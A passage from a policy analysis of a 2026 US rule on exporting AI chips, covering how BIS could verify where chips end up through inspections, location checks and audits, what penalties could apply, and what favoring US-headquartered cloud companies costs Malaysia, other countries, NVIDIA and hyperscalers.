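| The same, with surprise inspections | None | $300 million | 50% | $150 million | 5,000 |
| The same, with inspections and a $300 million bank guarantee | $300 million | $300 million | 50% | $300 million | 10,000 |
| US hyperscaler | $5 billion | $5 billion | 25% | $2.5 billion | About 83,000 |

The Texas startup could import only eight H100s without a license, instead of the 5,000 the November rule allows it in the Johor example. The telecom company could import all 5,000 it wants if Singapore and Malaysia let US officials make surprise inspections.

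The limit would apply to chips delivered since the last successful assessment. Chips that an assessor had found running could stop counting toward it, because they would be earning rent and customers would notice if they disappeared. A company that passed each assessment could keep growing, but it could never hold a large stock of unchecked chips.

BIS can't observe a company's future profit, and companies would exaggerate it. BIS could instead use the last three years of audited profit from the company's existing data centers. An honest newcomer would have no such record, so it would need an ordinary license or a bank guarantee. With surprise inspections, a guarantee for 1,000 chips costing $30 million would have to be $60 million, which few startups could arrange.

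The design would also take more staff to run than a headquarters test. If 80 companies applied and BIS spent 300 hours a year on each, BIS would need about 13 full-time officials. That seems affordable for a program covering billions of dollars of chips, but BIS would have to hire the officials before the applications arrived.

#### The case for American companies only

The strongest argument for excluding foreign companies is that meeting the conditions today doesn't guarantee cooperation in a crisis. The US government can order Microsoft to close an account or hand over records, and American courts can enforce the order. A foreign company's own government might forbid it to comply, even if the company wants to. That government might also move closer to China while the chips are still useful.

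A bank guarantee doesn't solve this, because the formula only works for a company that is trying to make money. G42 is state-run, and if the UAE decided that sharing its chips with China was in the national interest, losing $300 million probably wouldn't stop it.

This is a good reason to exclude state-controlled companies from the automatic system and decide their licenses individually, as the US government has done in the Gulf. It is a much weaker reason to exclude a private Dutch neocloud, because the Netherlands is a NATO ally and the company's managers would lose their business if the United States cut off their chips.

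American ownership also offers limited protection against seizure. The UAE government could seize Microsoft's servers there as easily as it could seize G42's. Microsoft could shut down its service remotely, which would at first limit what anyone could do with the servers, but the government would still have the chips. And the argument for favoring American companies includes no reason why they should be able to skip the security conditions.

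BIS could start with companies from allied countries, as the April 2026 bill suggests. But the bill defines an ally as any country in the EAR's Country Group A, which includes Singapore and Brazil, two of the five countries where BIS now considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. BIS would therefore have to choose the companies carefully.

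## How can compliance be checked after chips are exported?

BIS can check exported chips by visiting data centers, timing the signals that chips send back, and auditing the companies that sell or rent them. A hyperscaler keeps thousands of servers at each site, so a few visits cover many of its chips. Visiting every small buyer would take far more people than BIS has abroad, so BIS needs less labor-intensive checks to decide which ones to visit.

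Avellar and Grunewald compare ten methods that could be ready within about a year. They rate how reliably each would catch state-backed buyers, companies that buy through shells, and brokers who resell chips to prohibited users. The ratings are their own judgment rather than test results, and they don't consider any method impossible to evade.

| Method | What it checks | Who does it | Main cost | Rating |
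|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Location | BIS, exporter or auditor | Staff time, much of it replaceable by software | Low |
| Site inspection | Location | BIS or auditor | Travel and staff | High |
| Fixed cameras | Location | BIS or auditor | Installing secure cameras | Medium |
| Guided video tour | Location | BIS or auditor | Staff time | Medium |
| Random return request | Location | BIS or auditor chooses, owner ships | Shipping, and secure storage at embassies | High |
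| Signal-delay check | Location | Chipmaker builds it, exporter or owner runs it | Up to $12.5 million a year | High |
| KYC check | User | Exporter or auditor | Staff and screening software | Medium |
| Audit of KYC checks | User | Auditor, then BIS | Auditor's fees | Medium |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Use | Auditor | Local expertise | Low |
| Audit of computing power sold | Use | Cloud company reports, BIS or auditor reviews | Record-keeping | Medium |

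### Papers, visits and cameras

An auditor can pick chips at random and trace each one through the license, the invoice, the shipping records and the receiving warehouse's log. But buyers can forge papers, and a foreign reseller may refuse to open its files. This method is mostly useful for confirming that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers.

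Before a site inspection, the company sends a map of its racks and an inventory with serial numbers. Inspectors then choose some servers and compare their serial numbers with BIS's records. A serial number label is weak evidence, given the dummy servers in the Super Micro indictment. Inspectors can also switch a server on and check its chips' identity, because recent AI chips hold a secret key that they can use to sign a message. This takes longer, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number first.

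Checking chips by camera is cheaper than visiting the data center. The data center can install fixed cameras, each in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on another. Or an employee can carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack. The unpredictable instructions make it harder to substitute AI-generated video, though this protection will probably weaken as real-time video generation improves.

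Electricity use also offers a rough check. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers power monitoring ready for coarse detection. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the roughly 50,000 chips that NVIDIA's survey didn't find at Megaspeed's sites would have drawn at least 70 megawatts. A gap that large should show up in the power bills, but a shortfall of 5 percent could easily fall within normal variation.

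### How many servers should inspectors sample?

Suppose 5 percent of the servers on a site's list are missing. If inspectors choose n servers at random from a long list, the chance that all of them are present is 0.95ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing server, they need

1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4

Inspectors have to check 59 servers. This number hardly grows with the size of the site, so they have to check a much larger share of the servers at small sites.

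| Servers on the list | Missing servers (5%) | Servers to check | Share of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 19 | 95% |
| 100 | 5 | 45 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 57 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 59 | 0.6% |

The calculation assumes that the inspectors choose at random from a complete list and recognize every missing or fake server. If they missed half the fakes they checked, they would have to check 119 servers at a large site instead of 59. They should take the list from the seller's shipment reports, because an owner that has sold 500 servers can leave them out of its inventory.

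Sampling is much worse at detecting small losses than large ones. If ten servers are missing from a site with 10,000, inspectors have to check about 2,600 for a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one is missing. A hyperscaler's own inventory system is more likely than sampling to detect a technician's theft of ten servers.

### Asking for chips back

BIS could also have owners send in chips for inspection. It would keep a registry of serial numbers, pick chips at random, and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. BIS staff would check the chip and return it.

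Removing a chip for inspection should not disrupt a data center much. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, where technicians already replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips each year. In newer racks, several chips share a board, so removing one would be more disruptive.

A chip in Shenzhen could still meet the deadline, because a plane can carry it to Kuala Lumpur overnight. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring delivery by an established courier such as DHL, whose records should show where it collected the parcel. An owner could also move a missing chip's serial number onto another chip, so embassy staff would need training to spot this.

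BIS could estimate what share of small buyers' chips is missing by requesting chips from them at random. If 5 percent were missing, a random request for 59 chips would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If three of the 59 didn't arrive, the share missing would probably be between 1 and 14 percent. BIS would learn little about any one buyer, but it could compare classes of buyers, which it can't do using the known smuggling cases.

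### Timing a chip's reply

For a signal-delay check, a trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a message to the chip, and the chip signs a reply with its secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time this takes limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond in a vacuum and 200 in ordinary optical fiber.

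| Round-trip time | Maximum distance through fiber | Maximum distance at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km |
| 13 milliseconds | 1,300 km | 1,950 km |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 4,500 km |

Suppose a chip should be in Johor and the landmark is in Singapore. The closest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometers away. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be in China. If it takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in southern China or in Johor on a slow connection, so the delay only gives BIS a reason to investigate.

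The figures in the last column are correct as long as the chip itself sent the reply. The figures in the fiber column also require that the signal didn't take a faster route, such as a radio link.

#### How owners could cheat

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* warns that an owner could use "dark fiber", a private line without the delays of the public internet. The chip would then seem closer than it is if the landmark's operator converts delay to distance using typical internet speeds. For example, a chip in Hainan could reply in 20 milliseconds over a direct private line. If the operator assumed 50 kilometers per millisecond of round-trip time, the chip would appear to be within 1,000 kilometers of Singapore. An operator who used the physical limits in the table would avoid this mistake but would need landmarks close to the data centers.

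A more serious attack is to extract a chip's secret key. A computer in Johor could then respond in place of a chip in Shanghai, and the response delay would falsely indicate that the chip was in Johor. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting the key the main security issue. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, instead propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware. Their method re-identified up to 100 percent of chips, but only in small-scale tests.

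A smuggler who resells chips quickly may never connect them to a network. Avellar and Grunewald therefore note that the method gives little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse. BIS could set a deadline for a chip's first reply, perhaps 60 days after delivery, and visit owners whose chips have not replied by then. A 60-day deadline would be too late to stop a three-week diversion like the one alleged in the Super Micro case.

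#### Accuracy and cost

*The Chip Security Act*, a Foundation for American Innovation paper that supports location checks, puts their median accuracy at about 60 miles and says this is enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy". That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to reliably tell Johor, in Malaysia, from Singapore, about 20 miles away. Inspectors will still need to visit to learn which building the chips are in.

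Location verification would be inexpensive for a chipmaker. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost less than $1 million and that landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research showing that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. At the top of the cost range, 500 landmarks would cost $25,000 each per year, about the price of one AI chip.

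### Checking users and uses

Location checks can't reveal that a data center is serving a Chinese company, so auditors also need to look at records.

Exporters already collect basic information about their customers. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald want them to identify each customer's ultimate owners, directors and sites, and to screen all the names against US blacklists. Screening software can check the names quickly, but it will miss a hidden owner if its data are old or incomplete.

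An audit then tests whether the exporter did the checks. The exporter would file a report on each large customer in a standard format, and BIS's software would compare the reports with shipping records. This would reveal, for example, a customer that had received a thousand chips but had no report. Without this comparison, an exporter could avoid an audit by not reporting its most suspicious customers.

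For cloud companies, an audit can also measure how much computing power each customer used:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

A customer that ran 500 H100s for 30 days at 40 percent of each chip's peak speed of 989.5 trillion operations per second would perform about 5 × 10²³ operations. The cloud company can calculate this total from its billing and usage logs. Ansari rates such records as already usable for monitoring.

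When Avellar and Grunewald wrote, BIS did not regulate cloud access directly, so they presented these audits mainly as preparation. The November 2026 rule makes them useful now. It limits computing capacity, so an auditor only has to count the chips assigned to Chinese customers at any one time. Measuring total operations as well would reveal customers that stay just below the limit for months.

A cloud company's logs don't show what its customers rent elsewhere, so a Chinese company could split its order among several providers without any of them noticing. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud.

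Auditors will find it harder to apply the rule's exception for recommender systems. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but no one has systematically tested it on customers trying to disguise their work. Recommender systems may also need AI training, so detecting training would not show that a customer had gone outside the exception.

### One hyperscaler or a thousand small buyers

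Suppose a hyperscaler has 100,000 servers at ten sites, and 1,000 small buyers have 100 servers each, so the hyperscaler holds as many chips as the small buyers combined. Assume that each inspection takes ten working days of staff time, including travel and the report, and that an official works 220 days a year.

| | Hyperscaler | Small buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Sites to visit | 10 | 1,000 |
| Servers to check, for a 5% shortfall at any site | 590 | 45,000 |
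| Staff time | 100 days | 10,000 days |
| Full-time officials | About 0.5 | About 45 |

The comparison understates the work of checking the hyperscaler, because 5 percent of the servers at one of its sites is 500, while 5 percent of a small buyer's stock is five. To find a loss of five servers at a hyperscaler's site, inspectors would have to check about 4,500 there, or about 45,000 across all ten sites, the same number as for the small buyers. BIS would still travel much less to inspect the hyperscaler.

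The best combination of methods therefore differs:

- **For a hyperscaler**, BIS could make a few surprise inspections each year, have an auditor test the inventory system, and review how much computing power customers use. Fixed cameras are affordable when they cover thousands of servers.
- **For small buyers**, BIS could check ownership before delivery, then use signal delays and random return requests. It could follow up with a guided video tour and save inspections for buyers that still looked suspicious.

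If checks of signal delays cleared 97 percent of the 1,000 small buyers, BIS would have to visit only the remaining 30. Those visits would take 300 days of staff time, which is the work of between one and two officials. The saving depends on the software being hard to fool, so BIS should also visit a few randomly chosen buyers that passed.

### How many checks can BIS make?

Congress gave BIS about $191 million a year in fiscal 2024 and 2025. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald say would not fully close the gap in resources.

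BIS has stationed about a dozen export control officers abroad in recent years. In the early 2020s it made about 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year, covering every kind of controlled good. Visiting 1,000 small chip buyers would have used up most of that capacity.

If each official cost $500,000 a year, hiring 45 more would cost about $23 million a year, or 5 percent of the requested budget. Money is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than finding qualified people and getting host governments to admit them.

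More staff would not fix every problem, though. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) describes a Commerce Department audit that found officials weren't consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up. BIS has to make checks, record them and follow up on them.

#### Private auditors

Private firms could do much of the compliance checking. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes that BIS accredit for-profit auditors and require importers of certain goods to hire one. The auditors would be responsible for detecting diversion and would have a reason to find cheaper ways to do it. BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting them.

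BIS could help keep auditors honest by assigning them itself and repeating a random sample of their inspections. If an auditor inspected 200 sites and falsified a quarter of its reports, BIS would have about a 94 percent chance of catching it by repeating ten inspections, assuming BIS recognized every false report. The threat of losing its accreditation should then deter a large auditor from falsifying reports.

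### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make Commerce require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the original bill also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version of the bill in March 2026. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to add the bill to the annual defense bill. His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The House's defense bill included it by December 8, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

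The Chip Security Act may require less than supporters of chip tracking expect. The March version let Commerce choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so an owner might have time to prepare. This is a good objection, but Commerce could require unannounced audits in its own rules.

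Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The March text covers chips that a company exports, reexports or transfers, so it apparently would not apply to chips already installed abroad that stay where they are. Smugglers could keep buying from that older stock.

### NVIDIA's location software

NVIDIA acted ahead of Congress on November 30, 2026, when it announced that neoclouds (emerging cloud providers) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its free chip-monitoring software. The software uses data from servers and signal delays to assess whether chips are at authorized locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can show the results to BIS in an audit.

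The software covers more than 100,000 chips, a small number given that Megaspeed alone had imported 136,000 by November 2025. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA hasn't announced a start date, which chips the requirement covers, or what happens to a neocloud that refuses. The outlet also cites a report that the signed replies work only on NVIDIA's Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips. If so, the software can't reliably verify the H100s and H200s that appear in many of the smuggling cases.

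NVIDIA will also continue to inspect sites after delivery, and it now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers before allocating chips, according to a report in The Information described in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). This gives NVIDIA information that BIS would otherwise have to collect itself. But NVIDIA earns money from every sale, so BIS can't rely on it to turn away a large customer.

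Like the November rule, the new requirement treats companies differently depending on where they are headquartered. A Texas startup with servers in Johor would apparently not have to install the software, but a long-established Dutch neocloud would. The software is free and adds little work for a well-run data center, so exempting American companies saves them little and leaves a gap in the data.

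Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server seller with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin worries about delays for honest customers who have already passed screening, but says his company will use the Fleet Intelligence software if it helps those customers get licenses approved.

### Objections to tracking chips

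NVIDIA now requires its own location software, so it is hard to argue that the basic method of tracking chips is infeasible, but it is still unclear how well it would resist a determined smuggler. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." NVIDIA is a member of the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said the company's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

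Foreign buyers may worry that software that reports a chip's location could later be used to disable the chip. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says the bill's text "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the passage it quotes says only that no one may read the bill as *requiring* them. The worry has some basis, because IAPS's 2024 paper discusses disabling chips whose location an owner can't verify. Congress could answer this objection by prohibiting Commerce from requiring a kill switch under any other law.

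**It exposes private information.** A signal-delay check can reveal only a chip's general location, but NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence also monitors the health of servers. Cloud companies might not want NVIDIA to see details of their operations, and NVIDIA hasn't said whether BIS will get data outside audits. An independent auditor could run the landmark servers and give BIS only a pass or fail for each chip. The CAIS Action Fund suggests on-site audits as an alternative for data centers that keep their chips offline for security.

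**Location doesn't show who is using the chip.** Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving either an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Audits of customer records can help identify the user, and location checks are still useful against physical diversion.

### What should happen to a company that fails?

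BIS has penalties of increasing severity:

1. **Lost privileges.** BIS can revoke a company's VEU status, or send an American company a letter saying that it now needs a license for certain shipments.
2. **The Unverified List.** BIS can list a foreign company that it has been unable to check. Exporters then can't use license exceptions for that company. Under a policy from 2022, a government that blocks an inspection for 60 days puts the company at risk of listing, and after another 60 days BIS may move it to the Entity List.
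3. **Fines.** These can reach twice the value of the transaction.
4. **The Entity List.** Exporters need a license to supply a listed company, and BIS often refuses.
5. **A denial order.** This bars a company from taking part in any transaction that the EAR cover.

The Entity List and denial orders are hard to use against a hyperscaler. The Entity List is for foreign parties, so BIS could list Microsoft's local partner but not Microsoft. A denial order could cover Microsoft, but the government depends too much on Microsoft's cloud for the threat to be credible.

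Past cases support this. In April 2018, BIS issued a denial order against ZTE, a Chinese telecom company, which stopped its main operations within weeks. The government lifted the order that July after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and put $400 million in escrow. In 2023, BIS fined Seagate, a disk-drive maker run from California, $300 million for sales to China's Huawei. It also imposed a denial order but suspended it. A hyperscaler could probably expect similar treatment.

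A smaller penalty would be more credible. BIS could stop deliveries of new chips to one site or country while letting the hyperscaler keep running the chips it had already installed, so existing customers would not lose service. In the earlier example of 100 diverted servers, the gain was $25 million, the chance of being caught 25 percent and the fine $50 million. If S is the profit that the company loses because of the halt, it is deterred when

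0.25 × ($50 million + S) > $25 million

S > $50 million

As a hypothetical example, suppose a hyperscaler plans to add 10,000 chips in Malaysia and expects each to earn $0.60 an hour after costs. A one-year halt would cost it about $53 million, just enough to deter a violation. BIS may therefore not need to threaten the whole company.

BIS should publish the triggers for penalties in advance, so that officials don't have to decide during a scandal whether to punish a powerful company. For example, a site that can't account for 1 percent of its chips could need a license for every new delivery until it passes another inspection. Refusing an inspection could halt deliveries to the whole country. These rules would also give a hyperscaler's leaders a reason to look for dishonest employees and careless recyclers.

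A neocloud that depends on new chips might not survive a one-year halt, so BIS could start with a shorter one if the loss looked accidental. None of this would deter a shell company, which BIS has to stop before delivery.

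## What does favoring US companies cost, and who pays?

Foreign cloud companies in the five listed countries are harmed most directly, because they have to wait for licenses while American competitors can take delivery. Their customers may pay more for computing power, and NVIDIA may lose some sales. Most of the losses reported so far are in Malaysia, and many probably come from the new limit on renting chips to Chinese companies, which also applies to American clouds.

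The cost of favoring US companies is the extra cost of the November 2026 rule compared with one that treated American and foreign buyers alike. The rule was less than three weeks old in early December, so the evidence is mainly share prices, bankers' estimates and claims by people with money at stake.

### Foreign cloud companies

EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports that BIS will review license applications for the five countries case by case. That rules out automatic refusal, but a company still can't predict the decision or when it will come.

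Suppose the Singaporean telecom company in the Johor example waits six months for its 5,000 H100s. If each chip would have earned $0.60 an hour after costs, the delay costs the company

5,000 × $0.60 × 4,380 hours = $13.1 million

This is about 9 percent of the price of the chips. The company could lose much more if its customers sign long contracts with an American cloud while they wait. If BIS refuses the license, the company may be left with an empty building and a contract for electricity it can't use.

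An American cloud company that takes over the customers earns much of the $13.1 million, so the world loses less than the telecom company does.

A license could also help a foreign company raise money. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) quotes a Malaysian investment banker as saying that "no lender will touch you" once the United States starts an investigation. Lenders might see a license as a sign that an investigation is unlikely. But a company gets this benefit only after BIS approves the license, and a small neocloud may run out of money before then.

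### Malaysia

Malaysia has a lot to lose. Investors have put nearly $100 billion into its data centers since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Data centers and cloud computing made up RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion), or 35 percent, of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026).

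The table lists the main evidence of harm and how far the preference for American companies could explain it.

| Reported loss | Date | Kind of evidence | Could the preference explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YTL Power lost RM5.5 billion, an eighth of its market value | November 10 to 13 | Market prices | Hardly, since investors were worried about its exposure to Megaspeed |
| About half of financing deals for new data centers stalled | November 13 | Bankers' estimate | Only as a fear, since BIS had not yet announced the rule |
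| Shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings fell by more than 19 percent | November 17 | Market prices at the day's lowest point | Partly |
| Up to half of signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen" | November 25 | Forecast by an anonymous former project manager | Partly, but he was mainly describing capacity meant for Chinese clients |

The fall in share prices on November 17 is the best evidence that the rule itself did damage, because it came a day after the announcement. MN Holdings and Critical Holdings build power and engineering systems for data centers, and American hyperscalers need such contractors as much as Malaysian companies do. Investors therefore seem to have expected hyperscalers to replace only some of the lost projects, leaving less construction overall. They may have overreacted, and EconoTimes reports only the day's lows, so the shares could have recovered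 by the close.

Lost Chinese business probably explains more of the damage than the preference for US companies does. Malaysia's data centers have about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, and roughly half of it serves the Chinese market, according to people in the industry who spoke to Teoh. The limit on rentals threatens that income whether a data center's owner is American or Malaysian. NVIDIA had already told its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that the company has since warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits.

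The boom may also have been slowing before the rule. Teoh gives RM95.8 billion of data center investment for the first half of 2026. If that figure and Mustaffa's nine-month total count the same things, Malaysia approved RM27.7 billion in the third quarter, down from an average of RM47.9 billion a quarter in the first half.

#### Malaysia's own controls

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to send American AI chips out of the country. It requires no license to import them, and data centers don't have to tell the government who uses the chips.

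This makes the export permit hard to enforce. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said Malaysia lacked proper records of who had bought the chips, and asked the United States for the names of the importing companies (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). Malaysia could also collect the names itself by requiring importers to register. For new deliveries, BIS should soon have a fairly complete list from license applications and the monthly reports on exempt buyers, although confidentiality rules may limit what it can share.

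Malaysia is also unsure how the rule applies to companies that rent out computing power. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Johari asked about both licensing and data center services to third parties. His ministry arranged for data center operators to be told not to host or serve Megaspeed and the six other companies on the US blacklist.

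Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's remarks to parliament on December 1 are weak evidence that Malaysia accepts the preference for US companies. The Straits Times reports that he would accept a condition that chips produced in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, but rejected any similar limit on companies from China or elsewhere. BIS's summary of the November rule contains no such condition, since the rule is about bringing AI chips into Malaysia. Anwar may have been describing a separate trade negotiation.

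He did give one reason Malaysia might tolerate it, a $15 billion project that Google has undertaken there. That is about half of all the data center and cloud investment Malaysia approved in nine months. A host country that gets more American data centers keeps the construction work and the electricity sales, but more of the profit from renting out the chips goes abroad.

### Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

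None of the other four governments announced retaliation in its first response, and two offered to help with enforcement or were already helping.

Singapore said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). EconoTimes reports that Singapore is also exploring with US officials "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. If that lets vetted companies avoid some of the licensing, it could remove much of the cost to careful firms like the telecom company, but neither government has published terms.

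Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was prepared for the rule and would examine data centers more closely. She said Thailand did not want to be a hub for sending American goods on to China.

Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect investment. Earlier in 2026, its officials had raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary in an inquiry that the FBI requested. Ang cites a report that the officials found unused server racks with the chips missing, which suggests that nobody installed the chips there. The missing chips give BIS some reason to worry about Indonesia, but the raid shows that its government is willing to help. The United States would lose valuable help if the preference made such governments less cooperative.

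Queiroz (2026) points out in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* that BIS named no Brazilian company that had diverted chips, so Brazil has the strongest complaint about its place on the list. A Brazilian company that qualifies for Redata, Brazil's incentive program for data centers, may now need an American license that an American competitor in Brazil does not need. The Brazilian government was still assessing the impact on November 17.

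The limit on rentals affects Brazil too, because the country hopes to sell computing power abroad. Souza's *Data center no Brasil* gives the example of a data center for ByteDance in the northeastern state of Ceará. The limit could apply to that site even if its owner were American.

### Chip makers

NVIDIA's data center business took in $107.6 billion in the three months to October 25, 2026. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of this, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which summarizes the company's regulatory filing. The remaining $47.5 billion, or 44 percent, came from AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses, and was nearly triple the amount from a year earlier.

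The preference puts far less than the $47.5 billion at risk. That figure includes purchases by American neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which are exempt, and by buyers in countries the new license requirement doesn't cover. NVIDIA's split is by type of customer, so it can't be used to calculate how much foreign companies in the five countries buy.

NVIDIA gave its forecast for the next quarter on November 17, the day after BIS announced the rule. It expects revenue of $130 billion across the whole company, compared with $115.8 billion in the quarter just ended. But the next quarter has an extra week:

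- Quarter to October: $115.8 billion ÷ 13 = $8.9 billion a week
- Next quarter: $130 billion ÷ 14 = $9.3 billion a week

Weekly revenue would therefore grow by about 4 percent, after growing by 20 percent the quarter before. The rule could explain part of the slowdown, but limited supply or ordinary caution could also explain it. NVIDIA does not expect its sales to fall.

Another reason for NVIDIA to dislike a rule that favors hyperscalers is that some of its largest customers are becoming its competitors. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, notes that hyperscalers are designing their own chips to replace NVIDIA's, while neoclouds are not. Tunguz is a venture capitalist writing about NVIDIA's financing terms rather than export controls, but the argument applies here too. If $1 billion of orders moved from foreign neoclouds to hyperscalers, and hyperscalers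 met a quarter of that extra demand with their own chips, NVIDIA would lose $250 million in orders even though customers got the same amount of computing power.

The chip makers have publicly appealed to the national interest. NVIDIA said in January 2025 that the AI Diffusion Rule would squander America's technological lead without improving its security. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May that other countries' technology would fill the gap if American chips were not widely available. Both companies profit from wider sales, which doesn't make them wrong, but neither statement is evidence of how many sales they would lose under a preference for US-headquartered companies.

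### Hyperscalers

A hyperscaler gains time from the exclusion, and perhaps some customers who can't wait, but it also has extra paperwork. According to Queiroz, the monthly reports cover the equipment, its processing power, the quantities, the recipients and the other parties to each transaction. Even if the seller files the reports, the hyperscaler will probably have to supply some of the details.

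The reports should cost very little. If those for each of the five countries took 20 hours a month at $100 an hour, the total would be $120,000 a year. The foreign company in the earlier example lost over a hundred times as much from one delayed order.

The limit on Chinese rentals is a bigger burden because it requires more checks on customers. Congress may add to this burden. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) predicts that the bill will require closer checks on customers and documents for each transaction. These duties would also apply to the hyperscaler's foreign competitors. They would probably hurt a small neocloud more, because much of the cost of a compliance department doesn't depend on how many chips the company rents out.

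The preference doesn't help every American company in the business. Digital Realty, an American company, rents data center space to other firms and may lose rent if a Singaporean tenant can't get chips. Its Asia-Pacific head, Serene Nah, noted on November 17 that the rule was still interim.

#### Where hyperscalers and chip makers disagree

A chip maker wants as many buyers as possible to compete for its chips. A hyperscaler wants those chips for itself and does better if its rivals have to wait. This helps explain why Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act while NVIDIA opposed it.

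NVIDIA and Microsoft agree more about limits on the hyperscalers' own growth. In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to drop the Diffusion Rule's caps on middle-tier countries, although Microsoft could have applied for the rule's most generous status. He argued that customers there would doubt they could get enough American computing power and would turn to China. Microsoft made much the same argument as NVIDIA against a rule that restricted its own customers, but opposed NVIDIA over a bill that mainly restricted other buyers. Policymakers should therefore discount both companies' claims about national security.

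### Customers and national control

The cloud market was already concentrated before the rule. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received just over 60 percent of global spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, according to the market research firm Synergy Research Group. In July 2025, Britain's competition regulator concluded that the country's cloud market was not working well and found that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider each year. A customer who moves to a hyperscaler because a local neocloud can't get chips may therefore stay long after the neocloud gets its license.

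Neoclouds usually charge less than hyperscalers for the same chip. Suppose a Malaysian company rents 1,000 H100s all year and has to pay $3.00 an hour instead of $2.50 for each. Its bill rises by

1,000 × 8,760 hours × $0.50 = $4.4 million

The prices are invented, and it's too early to tell whether the rule has raised actual prices. Competition from American neoclouds should limit any increase, because the exclusion covers them too. A rule that exempted only the largest companies would do more to prevent diversion through small American front companies, but it would also give the hyperscalers more power over prices.

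Some governments want to own their chips even if renting is cheaper. Brazil plans to spend about R$1 billion (a little under $200 million) on public supercomputing for AI, which may require thousands of AI chips. The rule makes no exception for public institutions, so the Brazilian government could need US permission to buy them, depending on which chips it chooses.

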